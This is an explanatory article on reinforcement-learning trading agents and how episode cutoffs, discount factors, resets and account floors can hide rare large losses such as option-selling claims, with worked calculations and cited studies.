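# How short episodes, resets and discounting hide rare large losses from trading agents trained by reinforcement learning

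## Episodes, returns and rare losses in a simulated market

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. It suits problems that consist of many linked decisions, which are common in finance. *Reinforcement Learning and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Halperin, Kolm and Ritter, 2025), a guide for investment managers, discusses the execution of large orders, portfolio rebalancing, option hedging and market making. Trial and error on a live market costs real money, so the agent usually practises in a simulated one. There it learns only from the gains and losses included in the simulation, so a loss that is left out cannot influence the agent, however large it would be in a real account.

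### The trading loop

The simulated market is the agent's environment. At each step the agent receives an observation, typically recent prices and its own holdings, and chooses an action, such as how much to buy or sell. The environment then advances the market one step, revalues the account, and returns a new observation and a reward, a number that in trading is often the profit or loss of that step. The state is the full situation on which the next step depends. An agent usually observes only part of it, just as real traders cannot see each other's intentions or hidden orders. The policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and training adjusts this rule.

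The whole loop fits into a few dozen lines of code, as in the single-asset toy version in *AlphaZeroBeta* (2026), a paper on portfolio management. The `reset` function sets the clock to the first day, the position to zero and the cash to the starting capital. The `step` function takes the agent's choice (bet on a fall, stay out, or bet on a rise), charges a trading cost and moves to the next day's price. The reward is the logarithm of the account's new value divided by its old value.

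An episode is one run of the simulation, from a starting state to the step where it stops. A reset then returns the simulation to a starting state, usually with a fresh account.

Chen, Cheng and colleagues (2026) built a much fuller environment around options in *Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning for an Options Market Maker*. An option gives its holder the right to buy (a call) or sell (a put) an asset at a fixed price, the strike, on or before a set date. A desk that trades options with clients risks prices moving against it, and the agent's task is to hedge, or offset, that risk by trading the underlying asset once a day. Each training episode starts on a random day between 1996 and 2017 and replays 40 trading days of the S&P 500, the main index of large US companies. The reward is the day's change in the combined value of the options and the hedge, after costs. The environment marks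 the options to market, revaluing open positions at current prices at every step, so a loss counts as soon as prices move and not only when a contract expires. The episode stops on day 40. The next one starts with the same three options as the last, and the desk's losses don't carry over.

### The return and how far it reaches

Training aims at the return: the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with a discount on the later ones. (Investors use the same word for the percentage gain on an investment, which is a different thing.) If r₀ is the reward of the current step and rₖ the reward k steps later, the return is

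G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1, and a reward k steps ahead is weighted by γᵏ. Chen and colleagues set γ = 1, which means no discounting, because their episodes are short. In the toy environment of *AlphaZeroBeta*, the logarithmic rewards of an undiscounted episode add up to the logarithm of the final account value divided by the starting value, so the return depends only on the account's value when the episode ends.

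Halperin and colleagues compare γ to the discount factor in finance, where money now is worth more than money later. The sums have the same form, but the numbers are much less alike. With daily steps and γ = 0.99, a dollar one trading year away counts for about eight cents, a far steeper discount than any ordinary interest rate would give. Designers of learning systems have other reasons for a low γ. One is that an endless sum of rewards needs γ below 1 to stay finite. *Timescale Separation Enables Deep Reinforcement Learning Control* (2026), a paper on running a detonation engine, gives another reason. Learning becomes harder the further ahead the agent has to look, because more actions could be responsible for each outcome.

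The effective horizon is the standard measure of how far ahead a given γ reaches. It equals 1/(1−γ) steps, the sum of the weights 1, γ, γ² and so on. *Evaluating AI Investment Strategies* (2026) derives it for an investment policy that falls short of the best one by the same expected amount in every period. The discounted total of the shortfall is then 1/(1−γ) times the shortfall in one period. For γ = 0.99, the horizon is 100 steps. A reward 100 steps ahead still has a weight of 0.37, but at 500 steps the weight is below 0.01.

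The horizon is a number of steps, and the designer chooses how long each step lasts. A hundred steps cover about five months of trading if each step is a day, but less than two hours if each is a minute. The detonation-engine paper therefore fixes the time window first, then chooses γ so that 1/(1−γ) equals the window divided by the length of a step. By the same method, a daily trading agent would need a γ of about 0.9996 to look ten years ahead.

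### Two ways for an episode to end

Many learning algorithms update during an episode. They keep a running estimate of the value of each state, which is the return the agent can expect from that state onwards. Value is easy to confuse with reward, and Bista (2026) lists this confusion first among the practical pitfalls in *Deep Reinforcement Learning*. If a trading agent receives a premium today, the premium is a reward, but the value of the position that earned it also includes losses that may come next month.

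After each step the algorithm moves its estimate for the state it has just left towards a target. In the simplest case, with r for the reward, s′ for the state that follows and V for the agent's current estimate, the target is

- r, if the episode has terminated;
- r + γV(s′), otherwise.

The second line uses bootstrapping, which replaces rewards the agent has not yet observed with the agent's own estimate of future value.

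Termination is an end caused by the state of the simulation, such as bankruptcy. The value of everything afterwards is zero, which is accurate for an account that can no longer trade. Truncation is an end caused by a time limit, or by the price data running out, when trading could have gone on. Towers, Kwiatkowski and colleagues (2024) explain the difference with a car race in *Gymnasium*, which describes a software library with separate signals for the two. If the race terminates after a set number of laps, a car that would crash just past the finishing line loses nothing by it. If that end is a truncation, the driver should approach the line as though the race continued, so a slower, safer last lap is better. The same applies to a trading position that would collapse the day after the episode ends.

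The right way to treat a time limit depends on the task. In *Time Limits in Reinforcement Learning*, Pardo, Tavakoli and colleagues (2018) distinguish tasks that end at a fixed time from tasks that have a limit only during training, where frequent resets give the agent more varied experience. They argue that in the first kind, the limit is part of the problem and the agent should be able to observe how much time remains. In the second kind, they call treating the limit as a termination a common mistake. The correct value of a state in such a task is the discounted rewards up to the limit plus the discounted value of the state reached at the limit, and treating the limit as a termination omits the second term. For a trading account meant to run for years, that term is the value of all rewards after the last simulated day.

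Bootstrapping at the time limit adds back the value of rewards after the cutoff, but only as an estimate. Pardo and colleagues note that the method needs reliable predictions. An agent that has never taken a large loss on a certain kind of position has no basis for assigning it a low value.

### The insurance seller

The most important case for these definitions is a trader who sells insurance against market crashes. Buyers pay a small premium, and on nearly every day there is no crash, so the trader keeps it. When a crash does come, the trader owes a claim as large as years of premiums. Selling put options is one way to do this, because the seller must cover the difference when the market falls far below the strike price.

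*Risk Management for Hedge Funds* (Lo, 2001) describes a hypothetical fund, Capital Decimation Partners, that only sold puts on the S&P 500 with strikes about 7% below the index. On actual prices from 1992 to 1999, it would have gained an average of 3.7% a month, against 1.4% for the index, and lost money in only six of 96 months. Lo argued that an investor who saw these returns but not the positions would have thought the manager was a genius. A strategy that gains in most months but occasionally suffers extreme losses is typical of tail risk, the risk of rare, very large losses. The term refers to the thin far end, or tail, of a distribution of outcomes.

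*MLP-Initialized Reinforcement Learning for Exit Timing in SPX Short-Straddle Portfolios* (Wang, Ślepaczuk and Sakowski, 2026) applies reinforcement learning to short straddles, in which a trader sells a call and a put on the S&P 500 with the same strike. At expiry, before costs, the seller's profit is the two premiums minus the distance between the index and the strike, so the gain can't exceed the premiums, but the loss keeps growing as the index moves further away. After a minimum holding period, the agent decides every half hour of trading whether to hold the position or close it, using 17 numbers that include the time left to expiry.

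LJM, an American investment adviser, sold options on S&P 500 futures and collected premiums "like an insurance company", according to the *Complaint* (2021) filed against it by the SEC, the US securities regulator. In February 2018 volatility jumped on two consecutive trading days, and LJM's funds lost more than $1 billion, around 80% of their value. The firm's mutual fund liquidated the following month. The case ended in 2025 with judgments by consent, in which the defendants neither admitted nor denied the allegations (SEC, 2025). LJM's portfolio managers were people, so the case is not evidence about learning agents, but it illustrates how quickly an option seller can suffer a large loss.

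Ruin is a loss after which an account cannot trade again. In a mathematical model, it is a state that the account never leaves. Ruin differs from other large losses because a ruined seller also loses the premiums they would have earned later.

An agent has tail-risk blindness when its training return does not reflect the rare large losses its policy will cause. A milder problem, easily confused with this one, is that standard reinforcement learning maximises the average return and, as Halperin and colleagues point out, makes no attempt to control the spread or the tail around that average. *Tail-Safe Hedging* (2025) warns that such agents can look competitive and still suffer catastrophic losses. Yet an agent that maximises the average does count a crash, weighted by its probability. If the premiums are too small to cover the claims in the long run, the agent should learn to stop selling.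 It may still take more risk than the account's owner would like, and the usual remedy is to change its objective, for instance to CVaR (conditional value at risk), the average loss in a stated worst fraction of outcomes. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) takes this approach.

A blind agent has a different problem. Its returns leave out the insurance claim or include only a fraction of it, so the average return is too high and selling insurance looks profitable even when the premium is ruinously low. A tail measure computed from the same returns also misses some or all of the loss.

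### Four ways for a loss to miss the return

A loss can come after the episode ends, as when an option seller collects premiums until the last step and the market crashes the next day. Whether an episode misses such a loss depends largely on whether the contract can outlast it. In the straddle environment of Wang and colleagues, an episode runs until the agent closes the position or the options expire, so it includes any loss on that position. Chen and colleagues use options with 20 to 60 days to run in episodes of 40 days, so some contracts outlast the episode. Marking to market counts whatever loss prices reflect by day 40, but not the loss from a crash on day 41.

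The discount factor shrinks losses that come late, so a claim that arrives long after the premium was collected carries less weight than the premium. For a buyer of protection, discounting shrinks the benefit instead. Halperin and colleagues remark that a hedge may pay off only in a crisis months later, while its cost is due today.

Simulation and training can cap large losses. A simulated account may stop at zero where a real seller would still owe money, and a reset then refills it. Some training set-ups also clip rewards, replacing any reward outside a fixed range with the nearest end of that range. A cap can be a very small piece of code. The toy environment in *AlphaZeroBeta*, for example, sets a minimum account value just above zero before taking the logarithm, because zero and negative numbers have no logarithm. As a result, a debt of one dollar and a debt of a million produce the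 same very low reward.

A rare large loss may never occur in an agent's training data. Chen and colleagues compare their historical prices with a standard simulator that holds volatility constant. Such a simulator cannot produce jumps or prolonged crises, however long an agent trains in it. Historical prices are better, but the records are short. If a certain kind of crash has a 2% chance of happening in any year, there is about a 64% chance that 22 years of data will not include one. Lo calculated that it takes 475 years of records to estimate the probability of a 5%-a-year event with a standard error of one percentage point. People can also underestimate rare losses by relying on short records. According to the SEC's complaint, LJM arrived at its published worst case for one fund, a daily loss of 20%, by doubling the fund's worst day so far and rounding up, although its own stress tests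 on past crises pointed to far larger losses.

Lengthening episodes, raising the discount factor γ or removing a cap can each bring back a loss that the simulation would otherwise have produced, but none of these changes can add a crash to prices that do not contain one.

Four kinds of evidence bear on how much this matters, presented here from the furthest from real money to the closest. Calculations can establish exactly when a hidden loss changes the best policy, but only for markets simple enough to write down. The code of published trading environments shows which of the harmful settings people use, but not whether any agent has learnt to exploit them. Controlled experiments in games, simulated robots and artificial markets can test that by changing one setting and keeping the rest fixed. Only live records include real fills, costs and ruin, but they are short, and over a few calm months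 a careful trader and an insurance seller can produce much the same record.

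## Calculations on losses that arrive after the episode ends or are discounted

Neither a short episode nor a low discount factor is enough on its own to hide a large loss. Take a position that at every step gains g with probability 1 − p or loses L with probability p. Each outcome is independent of the others and reaches the account at once. Two lines give the expected return over an episode of T steps:

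μ = (1 − p)g − pL

E[G] = μ(1 + γ + γ² + … + γᵀ⁻¹)

Here μ is the expected profit of a single step. The bracket is positive for every episode length and every γ from 0 to 1, so the expected return always has the same sign as μ. With a gain of 1, a loss of 60 and a 2% chance of the loss, μ is −0.22, and the average return is negative even if the episode lasts one step. The sign is the same if the agent stays out of the market on some steps, because each step on which it trades adds μ times a positive weight. *Evaluating AI Investment Strategies* reaches the same conclusion for portfolios in identical periods, where discounting rescales a policy's shortfall without changing its structure.

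One trading experiment fits this result. *Incorporating Cognitive Biases into Reinforcement Learning for Financial Decision-Making* (2026) compared discount factors from 0.5 to 0.99 in 200-step episodes and found that none clearly performed best. The results were volatile, though, so a modest effect could have gone unnoticed.

The proof needs the loss to arrive promptly, and it concerns the true average, which a small sample can miss. For time to hide a loss, then, there must be a delay or too few observations. (The proof also lets the account trade on after a loss. If ruin is permanent, γ matters in a further way, because it sets the value of the premiums that a ruined account gives up.)

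### A premium now and a claim sixty steps later

Suppose an insurance seller receives a premium of 1 now and has a 2% chance of paying 60 sixty steps later. The expected claim is 1.2, so the seller loses 0.2 on average. An agent with discount factor γ values the contract at 1 − 1.2γ⁶⁰.

| γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Weight of the claim | Expected return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | no limit | 1.00 | −0.20 |
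| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.94 | −0.13 |
| 0.997 | 333 | 0.84 | about 0 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.55 | +0.34 |
| 0.95 | 20 | 0.05 | +0.94 |

The agent with γ = 0.99 has an effective horizon of 100 steps, well beyond the date of the claim, and still prefers to sell, so a horizon longer than the delay does not prevent the error. Discounting makes a losing contract look profitable when γ to the power of the delay is smaller than the premium divided by the expected claim. The smaller the expected loss relative to the premium, the shorter the delay needed to hide it. At γ = 0.99, an expected claim of twice the premium looks acceptable once the delay reaches 69 steps, and one of ten times the premium at 230 steps, which is less than a year of daily trading.

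Every increase in γ makes the contract in this example look worse, but this isn't true of all delayed losses. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a small example in which one branch gives rewards of 0, 50 and then −50. Its discounted value is 50γ − 50γ², which is zero at γ = 0 and γ = 1 and highest at γ = 0.5. The agent avoids the branch when γ is very low or very high and takes it in between. A moderate increase in γ can therefore make a bad trade more attractive if its premium also arrives late.

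Ending the episode early can leave the loss out of the return entirely. If the episode stops after 30 steps and the open contract is not valued at that point, the agent records a return of +1, whatever γ is.

Lengthening the episode exposes the loss only if the episode is much longer than the settlement delay. If the agent sells one contract at every step of an undiscounted episode of T steps, where T is at least 60, it collects T premiums, but only T − 60 of the contracts settle before the episode ends. The expected return is T − 1.2(T − 60), or 72 − 0.2T, which stays positive until T reaches 360, six times the delay. In an episode of 252 steps, a trading year, constant selling appears to earn an expected 21.6, but it loses an expected 50.4 once every contract has settled.

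Those figures are for an agent that either always sells or never does. An agent that can observe the time remaining would do better to sell only in the last 60 steps, whatever the episode's length, because any claims from those sales would arrive after the episode ends. Pardo and colleagues describe the same incentive in a two-state problem called the Last Moment problem. The agent can stay where it is for a reward of 0, or jump for a reward of 1 into a trap where it receives −1 at each later step. The best plan is to wait until the final step and then jump. They regard this as correct behaviour because their problem really does end at that step.

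Some methods avoid both difficulties by running each simulated path to the contract's final date. *Is Deep Hedging Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) discusses deep hedging, in which a neural network learns to offset the risk of an option. The network receives a learning signal only once per path, at the end, and the method has no value function. If the path runs until the option expires and the final result is not discounted, the total includes the option's full payout.

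### The length of a step

These formulas measure delay in steps, so shortening each step increases the number of steps before a loss arrives. US stocks trade for 390 minutes a day. If an agent acts every minute with γ = 0.99, a loss at the same time tomorrow has a weight of 0.99³⁹⁰, about 2%. A claim sixty trading days away would arrive after 23,400 steps, and γ would have to exceed 0.99999 for the contract's expected discounted return to be negative.

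*Making Deep Q-learning methods robust to time discretization* (2019) sets the discount factor γ according to the length of the step, as the detonation-engine paper does. A discount factor of 0.99 per 390-minute trading day becomes 0.99^(1/390), or roughly 0.99997, per minute.

The trading task in *Decoupled Continuous-Time Reinforcement Learning via Hamiltonian Flow* (2026) uses minute-by-minute prices for 20 large-company stocks in two-week episodes, and the agent makes between 1,600 and 2,100 decisions per episode at irregular intervals. If γ were 0.99 at each decision, a loss 1,600 decisions ahead would weigh about one ten-millionth as much as an immediate one. At the start of an episode, the agent would give little weight to losses in nearly all of what follows, although the simulation includes them.

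Raising γ restores the weight of late losses, but it doesn't make actions easier to tell apart when steps are very short. As the same paper explains, the estimated value of every action approaches the value of the state itself as steps become very short. An agent that acts for one minute and then returns to its usual policy ends up in almost the same position whatever it did in that minute. The differences in value it must learn from are small and easily lost in price noise.

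### What marking to market repairs

The delayed contract was harmful because the premium counted immediately but the liability counted only when it fell due. Marking to market records the liability on the first day. *Hedging using reinforcement learning* (Cannelli, Nuti and colleagues, 2020) calls the first method the cash-flow formulation, in which the agent sees only contractual payments, and the second the profit-and-loss formulation, in which the agent also has a price for the contract at every step.

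How much the repair achieves depends on the price of the liability. The table below shows its effect for the sixty-step contract, assuming that the price doesn't move before settlement. The reward on the day of sale is the premium minus the price of the liability. At settlement, the actual claim, if any, replaces the liability.

| Price of the open contract | Reward on sale | Expected reward at settlement | Return at γ = 0.99 | Return in a 30-step episode |
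|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (cash flows only) | +1.0 | −1.2 | +0.34 | +1.0 |
| 0.6 (a model that halves the risk) | +0.4 | −0.6 | +0.07 | +0.4 |
| 1.0 (the price the buyer paid) | 0 | −0.2 | −0.11 | 0 |
| 1.2 (the true expected claim) | −0.2 | 0 | −0.20 | −0.2 |

Using the true price records the whole expected loss on the day of the sale, so neither γ nor the end of the episode can reduce it. Using the price the buyer paid also removes the illusory profit, even though that price is too low. A pricing model that underestimates the risk restores part of that profit, and an agent trained on its prices would learn to sell.

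The options environment of Chen and colleagues resembles the third row. New contracts enter the book at the midpoint between the market's buying and selling prices, so taking one on earns nothing by itself. On day 40 the simulation values the remaining options at market prices and assigns zero value to anything that happens later. This is nearly right for a desk that could close its book at those prices, and the main omission is the cost of closing it.

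Prices at every step also make learning easier. Cannelli and colleagues argue that a hedging agent with these prices can judge each decision by its immediate result, and they train theirs with a simple algorithm that ignores the future. They add that this doesn't guarantee the best final outcome once trading has costs. Cao, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Deep Hedging of Derivatives Using Reinforcement Learning*, found that a fairly simple valuation model works well and need not match the process that generates the prices. This is reassuring for agents that hedge contracts someone else has chosen. An agent that decides for itself whether to sell is more exposed to pricing errors, because it can seek out the contracts that the model prices too low.

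A sudden jump is harder to deal with than a gradual loss. Marking to market spreads a gradual loss over many days, so the agent can learn to reduce a position as it deteriorates. A jump during the episode counts in full, but by then it is too late to reduce the position. If the jump comes the day after the episode ends, the last price reflects only what the market expected of it.

*X Hedging* (2026) studies daily hedging of a 30-day call option, without trading costs, in a simulated market where prices can jump. The trader cannot adjust the hedge during a jump, so the errors are largest when conditions are worst. The learned strategy had fewer extreme losses than the textbook hedge, though jumps also worsened its results. Protecting against jumps usually requires buying other options, which an agent restricted to trading the underlying asset cannot do.

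### Bootstrapping from states the agent has never visited

Bootstrapping at the time limit is a second way to account for a loss that comes after the cutoff. According to Gymnasium's *Handling Time Limits*, older programs often didn't do this because they used a single "done" signal for both terminations and truncations. The fix takes one line of code, but the agent still has to learn the added estimate from experience.

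Suppose again that every episode starts with an empty account and stops after 30 steps, and that the agent sells a contract on the first step. It keeps a table with one value for each age of the contract, and every value starts at zero. When the episode stops at age 30, the program correctly uses the value for that age instead of assuming that nothing follows. But the algorithm updates a value only when the agent moves on from that state, and no episode continues past age 30, so that value stays at zero. Later updates carry the zero back through the younger ages, and the agent values selling at +1. A neural network would instead estimate the value at age 30 from younger contracts, none of which has ever produced a loss.

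The remedy is to vary the starting states, which Pardo and colleagues recommend whenever time limits keep an agent from exploring. If episodes begin with an open contract of random age between 0 and 59 steps, half of them run through a settlement date, and one in a hundred of those includes a claim. Over many episodes, the cost of those claims enters the values for the oldest contracts first, then those for newer contracts, back to the day of sale. The agent can then learn about a sixty-step risk from thirty-step episodes, even though no single episode contains both the premium and the claim.

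This is impossible if the environment always resets to an empty account, or if it starts on varied dates but never with old positions. Marking to market also helps, because the price of an open contract reflects something about its future without the agent having to experience it.

### Crashes missing from training

Suppose a crash has a 1 in 2,500 chance of happening on any trading day, which averages about one crash a decade. The probability that a 252-day episode includes at least one crash is 1 − (1 − 1/2,500)²⁵², or 9.6%. An insurance seller will therefore have an unbroken run of gains in about nine in ten episodes.

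In a simulator that can generate crashes, this slows learning but doesn't bias it. The chance that the agent has seen no crash is still 36% after ten episodes, but below 1% after fifty. Telling a slightly unprofitable trade from a profitable one takes much longer. If the expected claims are 20% above the premiums, the observed crash rate has to be within about a sixth of the true rate. Getting that close with a margin of two standard errors takes about 144 crashes, or more than 1,400 years of daily prices, which a simulator can generate but no market has.

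Designers can shorten the wait for a crash by making crashes more common in the simulator and then correcting for the change. Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008) use this technique, called importance sampling, in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*. If the simulator produces crashes fifty times as often as in reality, the algorithm gives each one a fiftieth of its normal weight and slightly raises the weight of ordinary days. The average stays the same, but the agent sees enough crashes to estimate it. Frank and colleagues prove that their methods converge when evaluating a fixed policy. The methods require a simulator with an adjustable crash probability, and someone must still supply the true probability for the correction.

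Historical prices can't be adjusted in this way. Chen and colleagues trained each agent for 60,000 episodes of 40 days, or 2.4 million simulated days, using a price history of only about 5,500 trading days. The average day therefore appeared more than 400 times. If a simulation generated 2.4 million days independently, it would contain about 960 crashes of a kind that happens once every 2,500 days on average. The price history would be expected to contain about two, with an 11% chance of containing none.

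Replaying the record is still useful because the client orders differ each time, so the agent goes through the 2008 crisis with many different books of options. But prices always follow the same path, and an agent with enough inputs could memorise the days that led up to the crisis. Chen and colleagues cite the small number of independent periods of stress as a reason for giving their agent only two inputs, the index level and the book's exposure to it.

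The same shortage affects their test. On prices from 2018 to 2023, the agent reduced the average loss in the worst 5% of episodes by 2.5 points, or 3.1%, compared with delta hedging, the textbook method of offsetting a book's exposure to small price moves. The 95% interval for the gain ran from 1.1 to 3.8 points after allowing for overlapping episodes that start on the same date. But all 1,386 starting dates lie on one price path, and resampling blocks of 63 trading days to account for this widened the interval to between −2.1 and +8.1 points. That interval includes zero, so the result is not statistically clear despite the thousands of test episodes.

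A long, real price history can also contain almost none of the losses that matter. The economics blog Econbrowser notes that Lo's put-selling fund would have made money every year from 1992 to 1999. If a designer split that history into eight calendar-year episodes, all eight would be profitable, and replaying them many times would only reinforce the agent's put-selling.

The evidence varies on how much a policy suffers when its training data contains no crash. Cannelli and colleagues warn that an agent trained only on simulated data cannot make informed decisions in an unusual market. In the study by Chen and colleagues, an agent trained on a simulator without crashes did about 1% worse than delta hedging in the worst episodes, while agents trained on historical prices did about 3% better. Setting the simulator's volatility in advance to the test period's true value only brought its agent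 level with delta hedging, so the average size of price moves doesn't explain the difference.

*Constrained deep learning for pricing and hedging european options in incomplete markets* (2025) found a milder effect. A hedging network trained without jumps in volatility was tested with moderately frequent ones. Its results became more spread out and the tail of losses slightly heavier, but the hedge still worked reasonably well. Both studies used agents trained to reduce risk. Neither let the agent choose to sell insurance, which would give it a stronger incentive to exploit the gap.

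Ordinary tests may not reveal the damage. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* compared a policy trained on the losses as they occurred with one whose training included an explicit statistical model of extreme losses. The two were nearly indistinguishable on the general test sample, but the second made smaller hedging errors over much of the range on a sample restricted to extreme market outcomes. An average over normal episodes would not have separated the two policies. Because extreme outcomes are rare by construction, the result doesn't show that the second policy is safer by the same margin in everyday trading.

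### The case for discounting and short episodes

Apart from the reasons already given, a γ below 1 makes the agent's estimates less noisy, because distant rewards depend on a long chain of chance events. A bound that Jiang and colleagues proved in 2015, which *Mitigating Planner Overfitting in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2018) sets out, divides the possible cost of planning with a lower discount factor γ′ into two terms. One is the cost of short-sightedness, at most

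(γ − γ′) / ((1 − γ)(1 − γ′))

times the largest reward. The other is estimation error, which shrinks when γ′ falls or the amount of data grows. With little data a low γ′ can give the better policy, and the best choice of γ′ rises as data accumulate.

Amit, Meir and Ciosek (2020), in *Discount Factor as a Regularizer in Reinforcement Learning*, explain why training with a lower discount factor, γ, can help. They prove that, for a common family of algorithms, lowering γ is equivalent to keeping it high and adding a penalty on the square of the agent's value estimates, along with some rescaling. The penalty pulls extreme estimates towards zero, which reduces the effect of chance results in a small sample. In 1,000 randomly generated grid worlds with a true discount factor of 0.99, training with a lower one gave clearly more accurate value estimates when data were scarce.

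*Deep Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Algorithm Configuration* (2025) reports that larger discount factors help with long-term planning but make learning less stable. So a designer who sets γ to 0.9999 may get an agent that learns nothing useful.

But the argument is weaker for rare losses, because the penalty shrinks an extreme estimate whether it is a fluke or the correct value of a position about to face a claim. Amit and colleagues also found that a lower γ helps less when the data cover some states much more thickly than others, and that it does nothing for states the agent never visits. *Comparison and Unification of Three Regularization Methods in Batch Reinforcement Learning* (2021) similarly finds that the correction is strongest where there is most data, when it should be strongest where there is least. Trading data are very uneven, with thousands of calm days and a handful of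 crashes.

The choice of γ also depends on the type of simulator. In the bound above, four times as much data halves the estimation error but does not reduce the error from short-sightedness. An artificial market can generate almost unlimited data, so a shortage of data is a weak reason for a low γ there. Historical prices are limited, so marking to market is the better solution for them. It records most losses earlier, at the step when prices change, and the result at the start of this section shows that a low γ does little harm when losses arrive promptly.

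Training can use short episodes for the more varied experience that frequent resets give without assigning a value of zero to whatever follows the cutoff. Pardo and colleagues trained a simulated robot in short episodes to keep hopping far beyond their length by bootstrapping at the time limit, which means counting the estimated value of the state reached there.

Some traders have finite mandates. A manager may, for example, hold a portfolio for one quarter and then hand it over. An episode of one quarter describes that job accurately if the manager must close any open positions at market prices on the last day and the reward includes the result. In the sixty-step example, a well-informed buyer would demand a payment of 1.2 to take over the contract, which would turn the manager's profit of 1 into a loss of 0.2.

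If the manager can walk away instead, the +1 correctly measures the manager's interest but not the investors'. *Hedge Fund Risk and Andy Lo's "Capital Decimation Partners"* (Calculated Risk, 2013) quotes the economist Paul Krugman, who argues that a fund manager who receives 2% of the assets and 20% of the profits does well to take large, leveraged risks and collect fees until the fund goes bust. An agent has the same incentives if its training horizon ends before the claims come in, even if nobody intended this. γ is commonly read as the probability that trading continues for another step. Under that reading too, a claim should drop out of the sum only if closing the account cancels the debt.

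### Discounting also weakens aversion to risk

Two papers from 2026 show that a discount factor also interferes with objectives that give large losses extra weight, the usual remedy for tail risk.

In *Decoupling Time and Risk*, Moghimi, Coache and Ku (2026) criticise the usual practice of using one number, γ, for several purposes, including stabilising training and setting the agent's preferences about time. Their method lets the designer choose the discount weights and the measure of risk separately. The weights need not shrink by the same proportion at each step. For example, hyperbolic weights, 1/(1 + kt), fall quickly at first and slowly later. The measures of risk include CVaR and the entropic measure, which uses an exponential function to give extra weight to bad outcomes.

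Such a measure applies to the total outcome of an episode, so a good decision late in the episode depends on what the agent has already gained or lost. Moghimi and colleagues therefore include the time and a rescaled running total of past rewards (the "stock") in the state. For an episode of known length, they work backwards from the last step and prove that the resulting plan is optimal.

A small grid world shows how much the two choices matter. The agent picks one of six targets, which take from 2 to 12 moves to reach. In order of distance, they pay 40 or 0, 70 or 0, 40 or 10, a certain 20, 70 or 20, and 40 or 30. Where a target has two possible payoffs, they are equally likely.

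| Attitude to risk | Best target with γ = 0.8 | Best target with hyperbolic weights (k = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Maximises the average | 2 | 1 |
| Moderately averse | 3 | 5 |
| Strongly averse | 4 | 6 |

Each of the six combinations gives a different plan. An agent that maximises the average payoff without discounting would choose target 5, which averages 45. Neither discounted version of the agent chooses that target.

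Moghimi and colleagues also prove that, under smooth objectives such as the entropic one, the agent's ranking of actions approaches that of a risk-neutral agent as time goes on. This happens because discounting makes late gains and losses small, and a smooth curve is almost straight over small amounts, so a loss counts for hardly more than an equal gain. Under CVaR, by contrast, an agent that has accumulated enough can become indifferent to what happens next.

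Bäuerle, Pitera and Stettner (2026) show in *Policy stability and ultimate stationarity in discounted risk-sensitive stochastic control* that, under the entropic measure, the risk-aversion parameter is multiplied by the discount factor at every step. At a discount factor of 0.99, it falls to 55% of its original value after 60 steps and to less than 1% after 500. They prove that an optimal policy eventually settles into a fixed rule, and that if risk aversion is small enough, one fixed rule is optimal from the start, as it would be for a risk-neutral agent.

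The entropic value of a return G is −(1/θ) ln E[e^(−θG)], where θ measures aversion to risk. In the sixty-step contract, with θ = 0.05 and no discounting, the possible claim counts as a certain cost of 6.5, over five times its average, and the agent refuses to sell. Discounting at γ = 0.99 cuts this cost by three quarters, to 1.6, but cuts the average claim by less than half. The agent still refuses, so risk aversion gives some protection against the delayed loss, but if the claim comes after 120 steps instead of 60, the cost is only 0.57 and the agent sells.

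Moghimi and colleagues test their method on an investor who can pay for one goal halfway through the simulation and a more expensive one at the end. When the later goal is worth twice as much, investors with hyperbolic weights are much more likely to spend their money on the first. Strongly risk-averse investors choose safer portfolios and tend to take the first goal they can afford. The experiment tests preferences and includes no hidden crash, so it can't show that flexible discounting keeps agents from overlooking rare large losses. Hyperbolic weights alone don't prevent this. With k = 0.01, the claim after 60 steps has a weight of 0.625, and selling the contract still looks profitable.

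The paper's suggestion to take the weights from bond prices is more useful for a trading account, because those prices reflect what the market will pay today for a dollar guaranteed at a later date. At an interest rate of 5% a year, the discount factor for one trading day is about 0.9998, and the sixty-day contract has an expected loss of 0.19 after discounting, close to the true 0.2. The contract would break even at an interest rate of around 115% a year.

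## Calculations on losses capped by bankruptcy, resets and reward clipping

Even when a loss occurs before the episode ends and is not discounted, the return may include only a fraction of it. The simplest cause is a simulated account that cannot fall below zero.

An agent with an account of 100 can make a leveraged bet, one made with borrowed money, that gains 10 with probability 95% and loses 500 with probability 5%. The average result is 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 500 = −15.5. If the episode ends when the account reaches zero and the reward is the change in the account's value, the worst possible reward is −100. The average reward is then 0.95 × 10 − 0.05 × 100 = +4.5, so the agent learns to take the bet.

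The floor also makes larger bets look better than smaller ones:

| Size of the bet | Gain | Loss | True average | Average with the floor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fifth | 2 | 100 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| Half | 5 | 250 | −7.75 | −0.25 |
| Full | 10 | 500 | −15.5 | +4.5 |
| Double | 20 | 1,000 | −31 | +14 |

At one fifth of the full size, the worst loss exactly empties the account, so the floor does not reduce the recorded loss. Above that size, a larger bet increases the recorded gain but not the recorded loss.

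If a bet gains g or, with probability p, loses L, the average recorded result for an account of size W is (1 − p)g − p × min(L, W). For the full-size bet, this average is negative only if the account holds more than 190, so an agent with 200 would refuse the bet but one with 100 would accept it. After losses that cut the account to 20, the average rises to +8.5, so the agent has most reason to gamble when it is nearly broke.

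A trader who buys shares without borrowing can't lose more than the purchase price, so a floor of zero on the account's value is accurate. Short positions, sold options and borrowed money can leave the trader in debt. Brokers try to prevent this by closing positions while the account still has money, which usually works when prices move gradually but can fail when they jump.

### Who pays the rest

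Shareholders in a limited company are in the same position as this agent. They can lose no more than they invested, but their possible gain has no cap. When the company is close to insolvency, a bet that loses money on average can still be good for them, because creditors bear part of the loss.

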